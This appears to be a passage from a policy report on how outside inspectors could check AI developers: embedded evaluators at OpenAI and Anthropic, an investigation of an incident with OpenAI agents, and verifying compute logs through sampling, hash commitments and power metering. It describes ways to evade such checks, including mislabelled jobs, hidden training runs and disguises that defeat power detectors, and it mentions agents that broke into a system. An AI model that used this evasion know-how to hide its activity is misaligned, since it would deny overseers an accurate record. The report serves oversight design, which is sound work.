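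The investigators relied on AI agents to search and summarise the transcripts. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the incident. An FDA inspector who depends on a factory's own translator has a similar problem. Using another company's model would reduce the problem, if the developer let that model read its transcripts. Whichever model they use, inspectors of AI developers should read a random sample of the transcripts themselves.

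### Scheduled reviews, short notice and embedded evaluators

Outside reviews of AI developers have so far been announced and agreed in advance. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company shared existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and made key employees available for interviews. A review like this is a good way to learn how a company reasons about risk, but it could easily miss something the company wants to hide, because the company knows what the reviewers are looking for and helps choose the evidence.

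A clinic's coordinator needs hours to rewrite one participant's file, but a programmer with a script could alter thousands of transcripts in an hour. Cutting notice from a week to a day would therefore do less to prevent forgery at an AI developer than at a clinic. Whether anyone at the company can change old records matters more. If the system accepts new entries but no edits, and someone outside the evaluation team keeps a copy, the developer can't do much to falsify old records even with a month's notice.

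Advance notice could also lead a developer to run a test it had skipped, if it has kept the model. The result would still be useful, provided the developer dates it truthfully and doesn't claim to have used it in deciding to release the model.

Short-notice checks should be easier to arrange at an AI developer than at a foreign factory. The inspector needs a secure account and a confidentiality agreement, but she can get both months ahead, just as an FDA inspector can get a visa. She could then name one evaluation in the morning and expect to read its log by the afternoon. If the engineer who ran it were on holiday, she could begin without him. None of the legal powers or published company arrangements described here provides for such checks.

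In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised instead to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who watch models being trained, follow decisions about them, speak directly to staff and can verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

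If evaluators really had such access all year, advance notice would hardly matter, because developers would have no chance to tidy up before the evaluators arrived. If staff take more care while inspectors are present, as hospital staff may, a permanent inspector might keep them careful all year, or they might get used to her and go back to their usual habits.

Both companies had started by November, in different ways. Anthropic first named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator.

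OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are narrower than the September pledge suggested. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

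Of the four assessments, Transluce's is the closest to an inspection of how evaluations are run. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the work will take six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work, with more access, in early 2027. The article also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

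The assessors also have less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property.

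OpenAI's pilot has a fixed term, an agreed subject and a list of permitted contacts, so it is more like a long scheduled review than a visit from an inspector who can turn up anywhere. The rule about contacts may be its most serious limit, because an engineer who wanted to mention that colleagues had dropped some runs would have to expect OpenAI to hear about the conversation.

### The Hugging Face investigation

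The closest AI counterpart to a for-cause inspection is the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. OpenAI reached an agreement with them on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack.

The agreement set seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards, its plans to prevent a repeat, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. An FDA inspector following up a complaint can widen her search if she finds a more serious problem.

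The day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The Decoder lists the access METR thought a thorough investigation would need, and that list is a useful standard for comparison.

| Access METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them only on the last visit |
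| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the test. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data, which OpenAI compiled.

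The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators noted gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, selected by a broader search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators "significantly" revised and expanded their report as a result. If they had not returned, their account of the incident would have been worse, and they would have had no way to correct it.

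OpenAI deserves some credit for this. No law forced it to let the investigators in or fill the gaps they found, and they praised its openness. But an investigation by invitation depends on the company's willingness at every step. A company with more to hide could have refused the third visit without facing anything like the penalties for refusing an FDA inspection.

For-cause inspections also depend on someone reporting a problem, and developers' employees are often the only people who can. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Colleagues who believe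 the employees' account will be less likely to speak to an evaluator, even if that account is wrong.

### Trade secrets, model security and disruption

Developers' main objection to outside inspection is that it could expose trade secrets. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, and that on 5 October they were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

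Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that returning evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

The worry about secrets is reasonable, but it is mostly a reason not to publish them, rather than a reason to keep them from inspectors. FDA inspectors read drug companies' secrets, which the law protects. The EU regulation likewise binds the Commission's experts to confidentiality and requires the Commission to assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

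Redaction does more damage when the evaluator is a nonprofit whose only power is to publish. The FDA can reject a drug because of a finding that the public never sees, and the Commission can fine a developer on the basis of confidential evidence. When METR reported in November 2026 on how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted a lot. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both may well be true, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence.

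Apollo negotiated a partial solution that lets it tell readers where information is missing. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

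Security is a better reason for limiting access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and each evaluator with access gives attackers another way to reach them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and a later one in which attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either. But an inspector checking how evaluations were run doesn't need to take the weights away. She can read the records and rerun tests on the developer's own computers. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

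Disruption should be a smaller problem for a large developer than for a clinic with one coordinator. The Hugging Face investigators took up the time of nine researchers during an already unusually busy period. They also used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for their analysis, ten times what the FDA spent on a whole inspection in fiscal 2008. Companies that hope for trillion-dollar valuations can afford that. A small developer might struggle to, which is a reason for the inspectorate to pay.

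### Evaluators' dependence on developers

The people who inspect AI developers today need the developers' goodwill. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free computing services, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It depends on developers more for access than for money. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators would admit this so openly, but the same pressure presumably affects others.

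Some evaluators also have commercial ties to AI developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a good standard, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluator and applies the standard itself.

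Trial sites deal with monitors whom the sponsor chooses and pays, and embedded evaluators resemble these monitors in some ways. A monitor may hesitate to report something that would hurt the sponsor, which is partly why the FDA also sends its own inspectors, whom the site doesn't choose.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October 2026, METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Voluntary agreements could provide all of this, but a company could decline to renew them after an unwelcome report.

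The EU regulation deals with this by having the Commission choose the experts. A developer can object to an expert but not veto one. The Commission must also consider any contracts the experts have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, though the rule does not ban such ties outright. The groups with the most experience, such as METR and Apollo, got it by working with the developers. If the Commission applies the rule strictly, it may therefore have to train its own evaluators, and the FDA's experience suggests that this could take years.

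## Inspecting AI developers' compute logs

A compute log records which jobs ran on which chips, when, for how long and for what stated purpose. If the log is complete, an inspector can use it to look for evaluations that the developer left off its list and training runs that it did not disclose, since both have to run on chips.

### What a compute log contains

On a large cluster, a program called a scheduler usually assigns each job to free chips and records it. These three entries are invented.

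| Job | Chips | Start and duration | Model file (hash) | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48213 | 4,096 | 2 May, 310 hours | Writes 7c1e | Training the main model |
| 48377 | 8 | 16 May, 6 hours | Reads 7c1e | Hacking evaluation |
| 48391 | 512 | 17 May, 90 hours | None | Serving customers |

Software can fill in every column except the last, the job's stated purpose, which an engineer has to type. That makes the purpose the easiest entry to falsify and the easiest to get wrong by accident, for example when someone copies the settings of an old job. An inspector would probably ask about job 48391 first, because a company can't serve customers without loading a model.

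Up to three organisations hold part of this information. The developer knows what each job was for. If it rents its chips, the cloud provider knows how many it used and for how long, because it bills for them. The data centre's operator has the electricity meter readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, proposes that both the owners and the users of large clusters should declare what they have. A developer that owns its data centres holds all three records, so the inspector has no independent record to check them against. An inspector of a clinical trial would have the same problem if the clinic also ran the hospital archive.

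The log can help inspectors check three kinds of claim. One is how much computing went into a model. Job 48213 used 4,096 chips for 310 hours, or about 1.27 million chip-hours. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the job used 40 percent of that capacity, it performed about 1.8 × 10^24 operations.

The log can also reveal an undeclared training run, if some chip-hours don't belong to any job that the developer has declared.

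Finally, an inspector can check whether the developer ran its declared evaluations on the declared model. The hash in the evaluation's log entry should match the hash of the released model. In the invented hacking test from the previous section, the developer's report implied 250 attempts, but a log of every attempt would list only 134.

### Drawing a sample of jobs

Suppose a log lists 10,000 jobs, and 20 of them are falsely labeled pieces of a hidden training run. An inspector who checks 300 jobs at random has a 46 percent chance of drawing at least one of the 20, by the same formula as for trial sites.

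The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a shortcut for this calculation. In its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022) gives the number of items to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones, and β is the chance the inspector will accept of missing every false one. The agency usually aims for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detection. The table shows the formula's results for the 10,000 jobs, assuming each check takes half an hour.

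| Chance of drawing a false entry | Jobs to check | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 111 | 56 |
| 50% | 341 | 171 |
| 90% | 1,088 | 544 |
| 95% | About 1,390 | 695 |

One person could do 341 checks in about a month, but 1,390 would take about four months. The agency's middle target takes much less work to reach than the 95 percent that statisticians prefer, and it may be enough for a developer that expects another inspection next quarter.

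Drawing a false entry helps only if the inspector recognises it as false. Her detection rate, q, depends on what she finds in the job's code and output. A developer can try to lower q by splitting the hidden run into smaller jobs that resemble ordinary experiments, but the log then contains more false entries for her to draw.

| Hidden run appears as | Detection rate (q) | Chance of detection with 300 checks |
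|---|---|---|
| 20 jobs | 1 | 46% |
| 20 jobs | 0.5 | 26% |
| 200 jobs | 1 | 99.8% |
| 200 jobs | 0.5 | 95% |
| 200 jobs | 0.05 | 26% |
| 200 jobs | 0.01 | 6% |

Splitting the work into ten times as many jobs helps the developer only if each job becomes more than ten times as hard to recognise. The table assumes that the inspector succeeds or fails at each job independently, which is too optimistic. If all 200 jobs run the same code and the inspector fails to recognise the first, she will probably miss the others too.

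She can do better by drawing chip-hours instead of jobs, so that a job twice as large is twice as likely to come up. If the hidden run used 5 percent of all chip-hours, 59 draws give her a 95 percent chance of finding it. Splitting the run into smaller jobs doesn't change this, because the pieces still add up to 5 percent. But she would almost never draw an evaluation, because evaluations use so few chip-hours. Job 48377 used 48, against 1.27 million for the training job, so she would need a separate draw for evaluations.

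No method of sampling entries from a compute log will find a job that isn't in it. The FDA had the same problem with its incomplete list of trials. But an AI inspector can check for gaps by comparing the chip-hours logged with the total available, which is the number of chips in the data centre times 24 hours a day. The FDA had no such total to compare against, because nobody knows in advance how many trials there should be.

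### Matching the log to chips, bills and electricity

In another invented example, a data centre's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. The log lists 5.9 million of these under jobs and the other 1.3 million as idle, so it accounts for every chip-hour.

The inspector then checks the electricity meter. Suppose a busy chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1 kilowatt and an idle one draws 0.2. The data centre should have used 6.16 million kilowatt-hours, but the meter shows 6.8 million. The extra 640,000 kilowatt-hours could mean that chips were busy for 800,000 of the chip-hours logged as idle, which is equivalent to about 1,100 chips running all month.

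But if busy chips draw 1.1 kilowatts, the expected total rises to 6.75 million and the discrepancy almost disappears. Baker and colleagues regard this as a core problem, because there is no simple way to calculate how many operations a chip performed from its power use. The relationship depends on the type of work, the temperature, the cooling and the wear on the chip.

Cloud bills are easier to compare, since the industry normally charges by the chip-hour. If the provider billed the developer for 7.2 million chip-hours and the developer's log covers 6.5 million, the developer has to explain the other 700,000. But the bill won't show what the chips were doing, so inspectors can't use it to detect a job with a false label.

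A developer could also hide work inside a declared job by logging more time than the job needed. To test for this, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. Suppose the code and data for job 48213 imply 1.3 × 10^24 operations. At 40 percent of the chips' capacity, that should have taken about 900,000 chip-hours, but the log shows 1.27 million. Either the job ran at 28 percent of capacity or some 370,000 chip-hours went to something else. Both are believable, because use of capacity varies from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. An inspector who assumes high efficiency will therefore sometimes accuse honest developers with slow code, while assuming low efficiency makes it easier for dishonest developers to hide work.

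Nuclear inspectors face this difficulty too. According to the IAEA, an operator that removes material from a plant can falsify the records, or keep accurate records and hope that the loss looks like measurement error. The second method works best at large plants and where measurements are poor. Large data centres present the same problem. An error of 5 percent at a site with 100,000 chips is 5,000 chips, and Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips over several months. A method accurate enough for a small data centre could therefore miss the kind of run it was meant to find at a large one.

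*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a more modest goal that partly avoids this. The inspector only has to classify enough chip-hours to show that the rest are too few for a large training run. This works for a ban on training above some size, but it can't detect a skipped or repeated evaluation, because evaluations use far too little power to show up on a meter.

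### Committing to the log before the draw

A developer that learns which jobs an inspector will check can relabel them before she looks. It can't do so unnoticed if it has already committed to the contents of its log.

One way to do this is with a hash, the short code that changes if the data behind it change. At the end of each day, the developer's system attaches a long random number to each entry, calculates a hash of the two together and sends the hashes to the inspectorate. The hashes do not reveal the entries. (Without the random numbers, an inspector could guess at likely entries, hash her guesses and see which ones matched.)

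When the log has reached 10,000 entries, the inspector picks 300 of the hashes at random. The developer hands over those 300 entries with their random numbers and keeps the other 9,700 secret. The inspector then recalculates the 300 hashes, which won't match if anyone has altered a single digit. The developer also can't drop an inconvenient job, because the inspectorate already has its hash.

This works only if the developer hands over the hashes before the inspector names the 300 jobs. Otherwise, the developer could falsify the entries for those jobs and then hash the false versions. It also requires that the developer can't predict which jobs the inspector will draw.

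Once the hashes are lodged, 12 weeks' notice would help the developer rewrite the log no more than an hour's notice would. But the developer could still use the time to delete the code, data and model files that show whether an entry is true. It would therefore also have to keep these files for an agreed time, and the inspector should treat a missing file as a finding in itself.

Daily commitments would have prevented the backdating that FDA inspectors saw at Ranbaxy's laboratory, but they would not have stopped a worker from writing down a false result on the day of the test. Similarly, if an engineer starts a hidden training run and labels it "serving customers", the false entry will still have a valid hash.

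To catch that, the inspector has to compare the log entry with the job itself. She can read the job's code, look at the files it wrote, or rerun part of it. For a training job, she could start from a saved copy of the model, repeat the next few steps with the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could design code or data to pass such a test, and they list detecting these tricks as an unsolved problem.

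The inspector will also find many innocent mistakes. If engineers carelessly mislabel 2 percent of jobs, a sample of 300 will contain about six such errors. Each needs an explanation, and a developer that wanted to hide something might not mind a messy log. An inspectorate could reduce these mistakes by penalising them lightly but consistently, which would give developers a reason to label jobs correctly.

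### The nuclear mailbox

Nuclear inspectors have long required operators to declare their activities before they know whether anyone will check. At some uranium-processing plants, the operator reports its operations to the IAEA almost as they happen, through a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors then visit at short notice on randomly chosen dates. The IAEA developed these visits, called short-notice random inspections, for factories that make reactor fuel.

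*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the mailbox system. Every day the operator enters the plant's status, including the uranium it has received, produced and shipped, into a tamper-resistant computer called the mailbox. The operator also agrees to keep each cylinder of uranium on site for a fixed period. When inspectors arrive, they open the mailbox and check that day's entries by weighing cylinders, measuring their radiation and taking samples. By then the operator can't correct a false entry, and the cylinder that would expose it is still on site.

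The idea dates from 1984. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1994) describes a six-month test at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina, where staff made daily declarations and the IAEA inspected eight times. The test showed that the procedure was practical at a large plant, but it was not designed to measure how often inspectors would detect cheating.

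A longer holding period can make up for fewer inspections, and vice versa. Boyer and colleagues calculated combinations of the two that would give inspectors about a 50 percent chance of detecting a serious diversion at a medium-sized enrichment plant, which concentrates the type of uranium that reactors and weapons need.

| Inspections a year | Days the operator must hold each cylinder |
|---|---|
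| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

They thought that 10 to 14 inspections would be tolerable for both sides, since operators dislike holding stock and the IAEA dislikes paying for trips. An AI developer would find a holding period much easier to accept. A uranium plant can't ship a cylinder to a customer while holding it for inspectors, but a developer can keep one copy of a model for them and go on using another, paying only for the storage.

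The mailbox has the same blind spot as a compute log. If a plant secretly enriches uranium that it never declared, the cylinders won't appear in the mailbox, and checking the entries won't reveal them. Boyer and colleagues therefore add cameras at the points where cylinders connect to the plant, and rely on the chance that inspectors arrive while the undeclared cylinders are attached. If that takes 19 days out of the 351 on which the operator might risk it, and inspectors make r random visits, the chance that at least one falls in the right period is

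P = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

It takes 13 visits a year to reach 50 percent. By the same reasoning, if an inspector made four random visits a year to a data centre, there would be a 51 percent chance that at least one fell during an unlogged 60-day training run. The inspector would still have to notice that the chips were busy when the log listed them as idle.

Nuclear inspections also show that short notice is compatible with protecting secrets. For routine inspections under the standard agreement, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice if a site holds plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and at least a week otherwise, but it may carry out some of them without notice. In the 1980s, operators of enrichment plants agreed to admit inspectors to their centrifuge halls within two hours, even though centrifuge designs are among the industry's most sensitive information. During certain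 visits, a state can ask for "managed access", which lets it shield proprietary information as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came with.

The comparison has limits. Inspectors can weigh a cylinder, but a finished computing job leaves behind only files, which the developer controls. The IAEA's inspections also depend on signed agreements that oblige states to accept them.

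### What researchers have demonstrated

Work on checking AI computing is recent and consists mostly of designs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early design in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory, and developers would keep enough records of each training run to prove to an inspector how those weights were produced. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could build up an unrecorded stock.

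Later proposals rely more on hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips sign their own measurements of how much computing they have done, which would make the log harder to falsify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and describes receipts for every job, which a developer could add up to show that they match its data centres' full capacity. The same equipment could confirm that a model in use is the one that was evaluated, which an inspector otherwise has to check from the developer's own records.

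Other designs do not require changes to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device on a data centre's external connection that would record traffic for later checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into small groups, with connections between them too slow for the groups to train one large model together. Inspectors could check the cables with cameras and visits, without needing to see any code.

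Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually build six largely independent ways of checking compliance, from chip features to interviews with staff. But many components of the technical methods had yet to be built or stress-tested. Inspectors may still find it simplest to learn of an unlogged computing job from an employee, since large AI projects involve hundreds of people and a whistleblower programme needs no new hardware.

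The best experimental results so far come from measuring electricity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector learned only the patterns of the declared work (answering prompts and sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds.

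The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off many chips at once, but nobody has yet tested that. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters, and the test did not include an operator who adjusts their disguise after studying the detector.

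The detector's main weakness is the recording of normal work from which it learns. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors make that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses later training without raising an alarm. Inspectors can test the detector by running a known training job, but Kimpson found that this exposes only some of the failures. Inspectors would therefore need to control the recording closely.

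Kimpson reviews two other studies from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari. Their systems learned to recognise AI training from labelled examples, and did so with 97 and 98 percent accuracy. When training was disguised in some ways that were not in those examples, the detection rate fell below 50 percent, although Gargiulo and Kulp restored it with an additional test.

Probes on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a single meter for a whole facility could reveal. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Only one of eight disguises defeated it, and the method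 still caught at least 87 percent of runs using that disguise over a full day. In small-scale tests, the same disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

If that cost holds for large models, it would be a strong deterrent, since few developers could afford to double or triple the bill for a frontier training run. But all the power data were simulated. The simulated data centre also devoted 90 percent of its AI power to one main job, so a hidden run on a tenth of the chips would presumably be harder to detect. The meter detects a rhythm in power use that some other kinds of work share.

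Both methods are better suited to a data centre that claims to do no training than to the main cluster of an AI developer, which trains models openly all year. Detecting training on that cluster gives the inspector no new information. She needs to know whether the detected run is the one in the log, and to find out she still has to compare log entries with code, files and reruns.

### Secrets, the law and chips abroad

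A compute log is sensitive even without the models. A competitor could work out from a list of jobs how large a developer's next model will be, when it will be ready and which experiments the company thought worth repeating. A cloud provider's log also records the activity of its other customers, who have not agreed to an inspection.

Drawing a random sample from hashed entries limits the exposure, since the inspector sees only 3 percent of the log. For the files behind those entries, Baker and colleagues propose computers that both sides have checked and secured. The developer would load its code and models, the inspector would run her tests, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. Some current chips have security features meant for this kind of sharing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect a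 determined attacker could break the existing versions. For now, having inspectors read the files on the developer's premises, under a duty of confidentiality, is probably more realistic.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) raises a different objection, that some tools for checking how people use chips could give governments far-reaching control over them. This is a reason to prefer methods that record and report chip use over methods that can switch chips off, and to apply them only to very large clusters.

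Neither EU law nor US federal law appears to require AI developers to keep a job-by-job compute log or to open one for routine inspection. The nearest rules concern total compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites the EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order as policies that require reporting when a model's training exceeds a certain amount of computing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer has to keep some records to calculate such a total, but it can report the number without showing the jobs behind it. The European Commission could probably request the log under its general power to request information, if the developer has kept one. Requiring developers to keep the log, with daily hashes stored outside the company, would cost little and make that power much more useful.

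Developers can also rent or build computing capacity in other countries, where the inspector may have no right to enter the data centre or demand the provider's bills. A regulator could reject a developer's figures unless the developer's overseas providers open their records, much as the FDA can disregard a foreign trial it can't inspect. This works when the developer wants something from the regulator, such as access to the European market.

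Inspecting compute logs doesn't work for a data centre that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden clusters as a separate task, and suggest that states use export controls and energy policy to keep most AI chips in countries that cooperate. A registry of chips would help too, because an inspector who knows how many a company has bought can ask to see all of them. If a customer commits a violation on rented chips, it may be unclear whether the provider knew. Baker and colleagues would require providers and host governments to report suspicious use, so that a provider that stayed silent would share the blame.
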